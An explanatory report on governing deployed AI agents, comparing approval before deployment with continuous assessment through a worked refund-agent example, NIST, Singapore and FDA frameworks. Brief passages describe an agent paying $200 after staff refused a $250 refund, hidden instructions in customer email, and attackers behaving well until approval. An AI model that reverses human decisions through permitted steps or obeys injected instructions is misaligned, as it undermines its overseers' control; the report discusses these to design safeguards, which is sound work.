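# Managing the Risks of AI Agents After Deployment

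## What an AI agent is and what managing its risk involves

An AI agent is a language model in software that lets it plan a task, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process documents and write code, and give them access to internal systems for this work. If a chatbot gets a refund policy wrong, the person who reads its answer may or may not act on it, but an agent with access to the payment system may already have sent the money. Managing an agent's risk means judging what harm such mistakes could do, limiting them, and keeping both the judgement and the limits up to date while the agent is in use, because its model, tools and surroundings keep changing after approval.

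### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is the language model itself, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, turning its output into an action and feeding the outcome back as new input. The scaffold is further software that connects the model to particular tools and services, or gives it a memory. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US standards institute (NIST) wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), distinguishes fewer parts. It describes an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

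Neither list includes permissions, which matter as much as the software for risk. An agent with a refund tool cannot pay refunds until someone gives it a credential that the payment system accepts.

The following example and its figures are invented. A retailer's refund agent handles 2,000 cases a day. It can read customer records, send email and pay refunds of up to $200 without approval, but staff must approve larger refunds. A customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived cracked. The harness passes the message to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model produces a request to look up the order, and the harness runs the lookup and returns the record. The model then produces a request to pay $45, and the harness checks the amount against the limit and makes the payment. In one more turn of the loop, the agent emails the customer.

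The model does not act directly on anything in this sequence. Every payment passes through the harness, so a check there can stop a payment whatever text the model has produced. Reid and colleagues also place the points at which a person must approve an action in the harness. They caution that saying an agent "plans" describes a pattern in its output that people would call planning in a human, and does not imply human-like understanding or intent.

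Chess engines and self-driving cars run loops of this kind too, but language-model agents are more general. The model that handles refunds could probably edit the retailer's website if someone gave it the tools. It is limited to refunds mostly by its instructions and permissions, rather than by a lack of ability. This generality also comes with uneven reliability, and Reid and colleagues point out that for many uses, success across repeated trials matters more than success under good conditions. An agent that handles 2,000 cases a day and gets 99.5% of them right still makes ten mistakes a day.

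### Autonomy and authority

Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person's approval. Authority is what the agent may do, meaning the systems, data and transactions it can reach. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, though people often combine them in phrases like "how powerful the agent is".

An agent might work through a company's sales figures and supplier contracts overnight, choosing what to read next without anyone approving its steps, and post a report on an internal page by morning. Its autonomy is high, but it can only read data and write to that one page. It could still do harm by misleading the people who rely on the report or by copying a confidential price into it, but it cannot alter a contract or spend money.

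An agent that can pay any invoice from a company's main bank account, but only after a clerk approves each payment, has a great deal of authority and almost no autonomy. Its safety depends on the clerk. If the clerk starts approving invoices without reading them, or an administrator turns off the approval step to clear a backlog, the agent becomes far more dangerous within minutes, even though its model hasn't changed.

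More technically sophisticated AI systems are not necessarily riskier. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. OCC (2026) says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. It suggests that banks may classify uses by their potential consequences, the amount of agency given to the system and the degree of human oversight.

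In practice an organisation has to write both boundaries down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that organisations define which systems and data an agent may access, which classes of decision need human approval, and how the agent's authority may grow or shrink with its performance and signs of risk. Autonomy comes in degrees, and researchers have proposed various scales for it. A single agent can also have more autonomy over some actions than others. The refund agent has full autonomy over a $150 refund but none over a $250 one. The $200 limit applies only to payments, so it would not stop the agent from emailing one customer's address and order history to another.

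### Risk, and what an organisation does about it

Risk combines how likely an event is with how severe its consequences would be. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) uses essentially this definition and includes harm to individuals, communities and the environment as well as to the organisation.

An example shows why both halves matter. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays $80 in one case out of a thousand, which makes two bad payments a day, or $160. Suppose also that on one day in a thousand a fault makes it pay the full $200 in every case. That day costs $400,000, which averages out at $400 a day. The rare fault is therefore the larger risk, though most records covering only a month or a quarter would show no sign of it. A retailer that can easily absorb $400 a day may also be unable to absorb $400,000 at once, so the average does not fully measure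 the risk.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes risk assessment from evaluation. Risk assessment identifies possible harms, estimates their severity and likelihood, and sets the level of risk the organisation will accept. Evaluation tests whether failures occur, how often and under which conditions. A failure rate of "one case in a thousand" is a guess until evaluation tests it, and assessment is needed to judge whether that rate is acceptable. Some risks cannot be measured properly, and NIST warns that this does not imply they are either high or low.

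A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes harm less likely, smaller or easier to undo. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, lists such measures as an allowlist of tools, approval for actions above a set level, short-lived credentials that cover only what the task requires, and a register of agents with regular review by their owners. The retailer might add a daily cap on refunds. If ordinary refunds come to about $40,000 a day, the agent would rarely reach a cap of $60,000, and the cap would cut the loss on the disastrous day from $400,000 to at most $60,000. Once the agent reached the cap, though, honest customers would have to wait for their money.

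Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. With the cap, the rare fault costs an average of at most $60 a day, but the small errors still cost $160 and the misdirected email is just as likely as before. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out what organisations should do, describes residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". That wording is a little loose, because a reader could think it excludes the $60,000 day, since the cap has mitigated it.

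Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount of risk it is willing to take on. NIST's nearest term is risk tolerance, an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", and NIST leaves the level to each organisation, subject to law and the rules of its sector. An organisation need not set a separate appetite for an agent. The OCC does not require banks to define one for AI, and treats an agent's errors as part of the operational, compliance and credit risks that banks already manage. By the same reasoning, the retailer could start from the rate of wrong refunds it tolerates from human staff, if it knows that rate. The comparison is difficult because an agent may make different mistakes from a clerk, even if it makes fewer.

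A risk appetite is too general to act on during an incident. A threshold is a value or event, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated response. The $200 limit is a threshold because any refund above it goes to a person. Another might be $10,000 in total refunds in any hour, above which payments stop for review. Fixing the number in advance matters because a high total nearly always has a possible innocent explanation, such as a product recall, and people under pressure tend to settle on it.

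A risk owner then has to respond. This is the named person who answers for a risk and has the power to restrict or stop the agent. NIST wants organisations to assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating a system whose results depart from its intended use, though it allows for teams as well as individuals. A head of customer service who is accountable for bad refunds but cannot revoke the agent's payment credential is not a risk owner in this sense.

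### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance that the agency released in January 2023 and is now revising, sorts this work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and responsibilities, such as who owns the refund risk at the retailer and how often they review it. Map covers identifying risks in context, including who could be harmed, and should give the organisation enough information for an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, before deployment and regularly during operation. Manage covers deciding what to do about them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the options as prioritising, avoiding, mitigating or accepting risks. Govern applies throughout the other three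 functions. Most organisations would start with Govern and then move to Map, but NIST prescribes no fixed order and expects them to repeat the work throughout a system's life. The framework predates the current generation of agents, and *Mind The Gap* (2026) notes that it covers them under its general definition of an AI system rather than defining them separately.

### Developers and deployers

The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems and data. The retailer is a deployer. If it bought its agent from a software firm that rents the model from an AI company, both suppliers are developers. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both developer and deployer.

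A developer knows how it trained the model or built the software, what its own tests found and perhaps which faults other customers have reported. It can retrain the model, rewrite the harness or withdraw a version, and a single change may reach every customer. NIST points out that the developer often lacks information about how customers will use the system. The retailer has that information, and it can see which refunds went out and which complaints came in. It can lower the $200 limit, take away the agent's email or switch the agent off the same day. It usually cannot inspect the training data or repair the model.

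Information passes imperfectly between developers and deployers. NIST observes that a developer may not disclose how it measured risk, and that its measures may not match the deployer's. The retailer cannot tell from a good score on a general customer service test how often its own agent will pay the same refund twice. Deployers may also not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered.

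Barrett and colleagues propose that an organisation should take responsibility for a risk task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. In easy cases, this means the retailer should watch its refunds, and the developer should fix a model that obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email. The rule is less helpful when the retailer can see a fault that only the developer can fix. The official position is also unsettled. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as future work.

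### Four views of where the effort should go

Most people who work on these risks would accept everything above but disagree about what deserves the most effort. Some would have an organisation test an agent thoroughly, approve it before deployment and keep its task narrow enough for the approval to remain valid. Advocates of continuous assessment focus on the period of use, and would have the organisation revise its judgement on a schedule and whenever new evidence or a change warrants it. Others would apply stronger controls to agents with more autonomy or authority. Still others would enforce a limit on each action and make as many actions as possible reversible, so that safety depends less on predicting what the agent will do.

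These views overlap. The retailer's $200 limit is a limit on each action, and it could also be a condition of the agent's approval and a restriction on its autonomy. If the risk owner lowers it to $100 after a month of bad refunds, that is continuous assessment.

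## The case for approval before deployment and a narrow task

People who favour approval before deployment want a named person to sign one decision on whether an agent may be used. They also want the agent's task to be narrow enough that the decision is still appropriate a year later.

A single signed approval before deployment is easy to understand and hard to avoid. The person who signs accepts a stated list of actions and risks on a particular day, so anyone can later look up why the agent was allowed to send payments. Without this approval, an organisation may never decide how much authority the agent should have. Staff might give it a new tool in March and a higher limit in June, with each change looking small compared with the last, until by autumn it has authority that nobody would have granted all at once. Refusing is also easiest before deployment, because no customers depend on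 the agent yet and the staff who did the work by hand are still there.

Prevention matters most where harm cannot be undone, since monitoring usually finds a mistake after the agent has made it. Suppose the refund agent starts putting one customer's address and order history into emails to another. At 2,000 cases a day, spread evenly round the clock, about 250 of these emails may have gone out if the retailer takes three hours to notice. The retailer can stop further emails, but it cannot retrieve those already sent.

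A narrow task also makes thorough testing practical. If the refund agent pays wrongly in one case in a thousand, a test on 3,000 independent cases has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and the retailer receives that many cases in a day and a half. Nobody could say which 3,000 tasks would make a fair sample for an agent with a web browser and a company credit card.

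Many companies already work this way when an agent deals with the public. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, and found that companies were giving these agents tight scopes and strict guardrails. Typical jobs were turning submitted documents into structured data and answering customers' questions from a handbook. They were not yet sure that a flexible, highly autonomous agent had any viable use in such a role.

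### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has published detailed guidance that starts from similar reasoning. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, issued it in January 2026 and released version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is meant for organisations that build their own agents or buy them, and it has four parts:

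1. Assess and bound the risks upfront.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable, by allocating responsibilities and requiring human approval at significant points.
3. Implement technical controls and processes, from design through testing to monitoring in use.
4. Enable end-user responsibility, by telling users what the agent can do and training those who work with it.

The framework's advice on bounding risk comes closest to the case for early approval. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, summarises this advice as choosing suitable uses and limiting agents' powers. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, making it follow a set procedure where the work allows, and planning how to take it offline. It also says ordinary software with fixed rules would do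 some jobs better than an agent.

IMDA prefers access controls, which block a tool outright, to instructions, which the model may not follow. This matters for approval because an assessor can verify an access control once and rely on it until it changes. The assessor would have to retest an instruction with every new model, and perhaps with every new kind of input.

IMDA does not treat approval as sufficient, so only the first part of its framework supports relying almost entirely on approval. It says that some risk will always remain, and that organisations need to complement testing before deployment with continuous monitoring and should introduce agents gradually. It also describes the framework's four parts as a repeating process, in which an organisation that finds an anomaly in use reassesses the risks and perhaps tightens the limits.

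### The steps of an approval

The organisation begins by listing the actions the agent may take, and then assesses each one. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, did this before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests. It scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

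| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Assessing actions separately let Dayos approve the agent for passwords and refuse it for security changes, instead of approving or refusing the agent as a whole. But the result depends on the scores, and one looks generous. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, yet revoking someone's access after an hour does not retrieve the files they copied in the meantime. IMDA's account of the case reports savings of $121,000 a year on software licences but no error rate.

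IMDA suggests further factors for the assessment. The severity of a mistake depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, and whether it can change records or only read them. Mistakes become more likely as the agent gets more freedom to choose its own steps, the task gets more complex, and the agent takes in more material from untrusted sources. Using an outside supplier also adds risk because the deployer sees less of how the agent works.

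IMDA recommends that testers then check whether the agent completes the task, follows the organisation's procedures, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. It also recommends running the same test several times, because an agent can respond differently to identical inputs, and using a test environment close to the real one. People disagree about how well the results predict behaviour in use.

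Testers can also try to make an agent break its limits. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that answers staff questions from business data, and the company worried that the agent would reveal figures to people who weren't allowed to see them. The consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and held long conversations that gradually moved towards forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

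The next step is to set limits, partly to cover faults that the tests could not rule out. If a fault affects the refund agent on one day in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 days of testing, or more than eight years, to have a 95% chance of catching it, unless a tester provoked it. A daily cap limits how much the agent can refund even if nobody ever discovers the fault. Other limits narrow the agent's task. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, based on tax filings, property documents and similar papers. The agents extract, draft and check, and they start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. Human reviewers make every decision about the client.

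Somebody then signs an approval document. To be useful later, it should record the permitted actions, the versions of the model and instructions that the testers used, the results, the limits and the residual risk. If it omits the versions, nobody can tell after an update whether the approval still describes the agent in use.

Finally, the organisation introduces the agent gradually. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave two coding assistants to its own employees only. It kept them away from critical systems and did not let them connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, while it built central logging and a route to approved tools. It plans to extend the assistants to other agencies and then to contractors. A gradual rollout is compatible with approval in advance, but GovTech would not have needed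 one if the tests had settled everything.

### From accreditation to ongoing authorisation

US federal computer security once relied heavily on periodic approval, so its history is a useful test of approval before deployment. Under a process called certification and accreditation, assessors checked a system's security controls, a senior official approved the system for use, and some years later they did it again. In November 2009 NIST announced a replacement in *Certification and Accreditation Process for Federal Information Systems Transformed*. Ron Ross, who led the work, said the existing process "can be likened to an automobile checkup every three years". He wanted agencies to check their systems regularly, as drivers check oil and tyre pressure, because new cyber attacks kept appearing and the next scheduled review might come far too late to respond to them.

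NIST published the new process in February 2010 as the *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems*, which is separate from its similarly named AI framework. The process has six steps: categorise the system by the harm a breach could do, select security controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system, and monitor it. The fifth step keeps the signature, with an official explicitly accepting the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. An official who takes over the role must either sign a new decision or reopen the authorisation, so responsibility for a system doesn't lapse when someone changes jobs.

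Ongoing authorisation, which NIST spelled out more fully in 2014, changed how long an official's signature lasted. The official renews the acceptance of risk on a schedule or when a predefined event occurs, such as news of a threat, a rise in the number of weaknesses found through monitoring, a significant change to the system, or a breach of one of the organisation's thresholds. An agency that monitors all its controls may not need scheduled reauthorisation, while one with patchier monitoring can set a maximum period for each approval. The second revision of the guide, which replaced the earlier version in 2018, relies even more on continuous monitoring, according to NIST (2021).

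This history counts against relying on a single approval. The people responsible for a very large set of computer systems tried something close to that and judged it too slow. Agents add another reason, because a supplier can replace the model inside an agent, whereas Ross was mainly worried that attackers would change while the system stayed the same. Still, the reform kept approval and added monitoring to it. Ross's slogan in NIST (2012) was "Build It Right, Then Continuously Monitor", and he gave choosing and implementing the right controls as much weight as the later steps. The change also does not prove that the new process prevented more breaches.

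### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulation offers a way to require approval before deployment while still allowing the product to change. Manufacturers often want to retrain AI software on new data, but a significant change to a device ordinarily requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission each time.

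FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, set out the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. The method covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. For example, a company whose software marks possible fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from two more types of scanner. Its plan would state in advance which images the company will use to test the new version and how many fractures that version must find before release.

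The FDA sets strict bounds on these plans. The regulatory specialist Baumhardt notes in *Small Change* (2025) that the agency wants a limited number of specifically described modifications. A modification must also stay within the device's intended use, Healthcare Dive reports, so the fracture software could not start looking for tumours under its plan. The manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly. Any change outside it needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr. The FDA has already authorised plans of this kind through all three of its main review routes.

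An organisation could write something similar into an agent's approval. The retailer might accept any update to the refund agent's model if the new version makes no more wrong payments than the old one on the same 3,000 cases, but require another signature for a new tool or a higher limit. IMDA similarly suggests a light review for small edits to an agent's instructions and a full review for a new model or a change in autonomy.

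This is harder for agents than for medical devices for two reasons. First, a device manufacturer decides when to retrain its model, but an agent's deployer may learn of a model update only after the supplier has made it, unless the contract lets the deployer stay on a fixed version. Second, a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw and controls. A new type of refund fraud, for example, could make last year's test results worthless without any modification to the agent.

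### Agents whose activities nobody can list

The main difficulty with approval in advance is general-purpose agents. Conventional risk assessment needs a full list of what a system will do, and Reid and colleagues argue that no such list can exist for an agent with a broad scope. An office assistant with access to email, documents and a browser might book a flight one day and draft a contract the next. Its behaviour is also not deterministic, so an assessor cannot guarantee that it will do even a listed task the same way each time.

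Some assessors refuse approval, and Reid and colleagues say that many agents never get beyond experiments as a result. Others have the organisation restrict the agent's actions enough for a traditional assessment to cover them. These restricted agents can still be very valuable, but they mostly do narrow, procedural work.

A defender of early approval could reply that the method is working properly when it leads to refusal. If nobody knows what an agent might do with a company's systems, refusing seems reasonable, and a company that waits a year loses some benefits but can still get the rest later. This reply is strong when the agent could do serious or irreversible harm. It is weaker for an assistant whose likely mistakes would do little harm, because the refusal then reflects the form of the assessment more than the size of the risk. Refusal also may not keep general agents out of the company.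 Reid and colleagues note that consumers can adopt them without asking any risk department, and employees could presumably bring them to work.

Another possible reply is to split a general agent into several narrow ones. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends this over a single "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access. Each agent's list of possible actions is then short enough for an assessor to check. But Reid and colleagues stress that agents that pass their own tests can still fail together, for instance when one accepts another's error as fact. The assessor would therefore have to test the whole group, whose possible behaviour is again hard to list.

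Reid and colleagues raise two possible alternatives but leave the question open. One is to approve each of the agent's plans instead of the agent itself. A reviewer can probably judge a six-step plan for moving a supplier's files, even if they can't judge everything an office assistant might do. But an agent revises its plan as it sees results, so the approval means little unless the harness blocks steps outside the approved plan. Approving plans also requires a reviewer for every task, which removes much of the reason for having a general agent.

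The other option is to treat the agent more like an apprentice, who starts with limited work and takes on wider duties as evidence accumulates. Organisations already know how to do this with people. Reid and colleagues caution that an AI cannot be sanctioned or held answerable, so it would not be accountable in the same way. An apprentice also remains the same person from one year to the next, whereas a model update can change an agent's weaknesses while leaving its name and permissions the same. Some of the agent's record would then have to start again.

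### An approval for the refund agent

The refund agent suits early approval well, since its task is narrow and repetitive. Reid and colleagues even give refund disputes as an example of work for which an organisation can lock down an agent's scope. The retailer's list might look like this:

| Permitted action | Serious mistake | Can the retailer undo it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | Uses the wrong record | Usually, if no email or payment has followed | Only the record for the open case |
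| Send an email | Reveals another customer's details | No | Only to the address on the open case |
| Pay a refund | Pays twice or pays a fraudster | Sometimes | $200 per order and $60,000 a day |
| Request a larger refund | Staff approve a bad request | Sometimes | Staff approval each time |

Writing the list helps expose unclear rules. It was unclear whether the original $200 limit applied to each payment or each order, so an agent could have met a $400 claim with two $200 payments. The list also addresses the misdirected email. If the harness lets the agent read only the open case's record, and the agent keeps no memory between cases, it has no other customer's details to reveal.

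The approval would establish who accepted the risk, which actions the agent may take, and the most it can pay out in a day. It would also give the retailer an error rate on which to base its decision. If a test of 3,000 cases turned up three wrong payments of $80, the head of customer service could judge whether the expected loss, $160 a day at 2,000 cases a day, is tolerable.

It would not show whether those figures still hold six months later. By then, the supplier may have changed the model, the retailer may have changed its returns policy, or the staff who approve larger refunds may have stopped reading the requests. More of the messages may come from customers' own AI agents, which could write differently from the people in the test cases and try many versions of a claim until one succeeds. The daily cap might not reveal any of this. With ordinary refunds at about $40,000 a day and the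 cap at $60,000, wrong payments could rise from $160 a day to nearly $20,000 without triggering the cap.

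## The case for continuous assessment

An approval is a judgement of an agent as it was when it was tested. People who favour continuous assessment accept that the judgement may be accurate at the time, but doubt that it stays accurate for long or that anyone would notice when it no longer was. Most would still want an approval, but they would keep revising the judgement for as long as the agent is in use.

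### What changes after approval

The refund agent could become more dangerous in at least eight ways without anyone reopening its approval:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's new version is more trusting, and pays when a customer claims that a manager promised a refund |
| Prompt (the standing instructions) | Before Christmas a manager adds "settle complaints on first contact", and the agent stops asking for photographs |
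| Tools and their interfaces | The order system starts writing dates with the day first, so the agent reads 3 April as 4 March and refuses a claim as too late |
| Stored memory | The retailer lets the agent keep notes between cases, and one customer's false claim to be a "platinum member" stays in them |
| Data | The retailer starts selling furniture, and none of the test cases involved a damaged sofa |
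| Users' habits | Staff begin to approve larger refunds without opening the case |
| Attackers | Someone posts a form of words that reliably gets a refund |
| Other agents | A new warehouse agent marks late parcels as lost, and the refund agent pays for them |

The retailer controls only some of these changes. It can require a signature before anyone edits the prompt, but staff are unlikely to report that they have stopped reading.

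Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of requests. It also summarises a separate Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience in more than 40%. These users are not necessarily careless. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* includes more ambitious tasks and a better product among the possible causes, and most of the requests may have deserved approval. But a risk assessment that assumed a person would check each action would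 be wrong about more than 40% of the experienced users' sessions.

Attackers pose a special problem because they can behave well until the agent is approved. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) identifies three conditions under which no finite set of tests can rule out this risk. The attacker must behave exactly like an ordinary user during the tests, be able to see when the approval becomes final, and keep access afterwards. A group of fraudsters could meet all three by sending honest claims throughout the retailer's trial month and false ones from the day of the launch. A longer trial would not help, because the fraudsters could keep sending honest claims until it ended. The retailer would have to keep monitoring after the launch or restrict who can submit claims. The paper's guarantee for continued monitoring requires trustworthy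 reports of outcomes and a permanent stop at the first alarm. It does not cover irreversible harm before that alarm.

### The Irregular and RAND proposal

*AI Security Priorities*, by the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and others, calls for a risk management framework designed for agents. It argues that general frameworks such as NIST's are a good foundation but give less detail on memory, tool use and long tasks. The new framework would start from the written boundaries on autonomy and authority described earlier and require technical controls to enforce them.

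Assessors would then examine whole sequences of actions, since a harmful sequence can consist entirely of permitted steps. Suppose staff reject a $250 refund because they suspect fraud, and the agent then pays the same customer $200, an amount it is allowed to pay without approval. An assessor who checked each step against the agent's permissions would find nothing wrong, even though the agent had largely reversed the staff's decision.

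While the agent is in use, the organisation would monitor its actions, tool calls and changes of state. It would decide in advance how to respond if any of these crossed a threshold, for example by containing the agent, reducing its privileges or rolling back its changes. It could also trace each action to the configuration, model version and authorisation in force at the time, and to whoever was supervising. If the retailer discovered in June that a refund in May was wrong, it could tell whether the old prompt or the new one caused the error.

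This proposal ranks tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness in the published list of AI security priorities. Only 14 people, from industry, government and civil society, rated importance at a workshop, and only seven others rated the effort required. The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by effort, then by one plus the number of existing projects. The proposal's raw scores placed it eleventh and fifth out of 68, but it moved up because the editors merged some entries and left another out of the cost-effectiveness table.

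The scoring also makes the importance ranking fragile. A rating of 4 out of 5 counted as 10 points and a rating of 5 as 100. If all 14 participants rated the proposal, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would have moved it from eleventh to sixth.

Some of the authors also declare a commercial interest in the recommendations. Irregular sells security testing and auditing, and one author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND gave this disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The ranking is reasonable evidence that some specialists consider this work important and neglected, but not that such a framework would reduce harm, since the paper only proposes that somebody build a prototype.

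### A complete record for the refund agent

A small version of the idea fits on one page. The retailer could write this record for the refund agent:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design choice | The agent pays refunds of up to $200 without approval |
| Evidence | Staff review a random sample of 100 cases a day |
| Threshold | Two wrong refunds in 300 reviewed cases |
| Response | Staff must approve every refund |
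| Owner | The head of customer service |

Suppose a model update raises the rate of wrong refunds from one case in a thousand to one in fifty. The agent now makes 40 wrong payments a day, and at $80 each they cost $3,200, far too little to trigger the daily cap. But the reviewers can expect to find about two wrong refunds in each day's sample, so they will probably reach the threshold within two days. The head of customer service then turns on approval for every refund, after a loss of around $6,400. At the old error rate, 300 cases would contain two wrong refunds only about 4% of the time, so the alarm would be worth taking seriously.

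Each link depends on the others. If the retailer hasn't recorded the $200 limit as the choice under review, somebody may raise it to $500 in a busy week without changing the threshold, even though a single mistake can now cost two and a half times as much. Without a reviewed sample, the retailer has to rely on complaints, and customers who receive too much money rarely complain. If reviewers find wrong refunds but have no threshold, each one can look like an isolated mistake.

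If a threshold has no planned response, staff have to meet to decide what to do while the agent makes another 40 wrong payments a day. The response also has to be feasible. If the plan is for staff to approve every refund, and half the cases end in one, they would have to approve 1,000 a day, which takes 33 hours of work at two minutes each. A retailer that has moved those staff to other jobs can't carry out the plan, and would do better to discover this in a rehearsal. If nobody is responsible for the risk, the alert may sit in a shared inbox or reach an analyst who has no authority to change the agent's settings.

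El Filali and Bedar describe a similar chain, from a possible harm to a measurable requirement with a threshold, then to test results and a decision. That decision can increase the agent's autonomy as well as reduce it. The retailer's record should therefore also state what would end the restriction, perhaps 600 reviewed cases under a corrected version with no more than one wrong refund. Otherwise an emergency measure could become permanent, or someone could lift it just because the queue was getting long.

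Thresholds go out of date as well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating them at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters or large shifts in the data. This makes sense when January's returns differ greatly from November's. But recalibration can also hide a decline. If the error rate rises from one in a thousand to three in a thousand and the retailer resets its alarm to match, the alarm will stop sounding even though the agent is making three times as many errors. The retailer should keep the error rate it originally agreed to tolerate as a fixed reference point, and change it only by a separate decision.

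### Events that should force a new assessment

Continuous assessment does not require an organisation to rerun every test all the time. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, separates four activities that run at different speeds:

- continuous monitoring
- reviews on fixed dates
- scheduled challenges, in which someone independently retests the safeguards and the monitoring itself
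- reassessment after particular events

Under *R-BED*, an authorisation also has an expiry date and a list of conditions that invalidate it. A reassessment can renew or restrict the authorisation, escalate the matter, require a repair or stop the system. *R-BED* presents this process as a proposal and the benefit of its way of allocating monitoring as a hypothesis.

Different authors suggest different events. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives new integrations, a change in how the organisation deploys the agent, and changes in the data it can access. *AI Security Priorities* would add oversight when an agent gains certain abilities, such as modifying system settings or creating further agents. For the refund agent, a sensible list would be:

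- The supplier changes the model or its safety filters.
- Someone edits the prompt, adds or alters a tool, or turns on memory.
- The agent gains access to new data, a higher limit or a new kind of action.
- The retailer changes its returns policy, enters a new country or starts selling a new type of product.
- Another agent starts sending it information or acting on its results.
- Reviewers reach a threshold, an incident or near miss occurs, or news arrives of a new form of attack.
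- A safeguard fails a check, or the risk owner leaves.

The amount of work can depend on the event, as with the light and full reviews that IMDA suggests. A new returns policy might require running only the few hundred test cases that involve the changed rule.

Any list of changes that require a new assessment depends on somebody deciding whether a change is big enough to count. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds this problem in the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which ties new evaluations to changes such as more computing power or wider access to tools. The company judges whether a change is material, so a long series of small changes may never trigger an evaluation. One remedy is to compare the agent with the last version the organisation assessed in full, rather than with last month's version. Fixed assessment dates also help, because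 they apply whether or not anybody thinks something has changed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of leading AI developers review slow-changing matters once or twice a year, examine releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification, including how large a change in capability it would take. Deployers are in a harder position than these auditors would be, because they may see such a change only through its effects.

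### CENTRY

The retailer's reviewers have to decide whether each sampled refund was wrong. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that would instead estimate risk continually from an AI system's behaviour. CENTRY has access to the AI system's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. It can intervene by changing the AI system's data, hardware or model, for example by blocking a source of information.

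They define risk as expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the harm it would do, and p(ω) is its probability. They then divide the risk approximately into parts for data (D), hardware (H) and model (M):

R ≈ Rᴰ + Rᴴ + Rᴹ

The letters are labels, not powers. Each part has a budget, Bᴰ, Bᴴ or Bᴹ, which is the most risk that the organisation will accept from it. The aim is to satisfy this condition, where j stands for any of the three parts:

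Pr(Rʲₜ₊ₖ ≤ Bʲ for every j and every k from 1 to T, given the history up to time t) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability that all three risks stay within budget for the next T steps should be at least 1 − δ, which is 95% when δ is 0.05.

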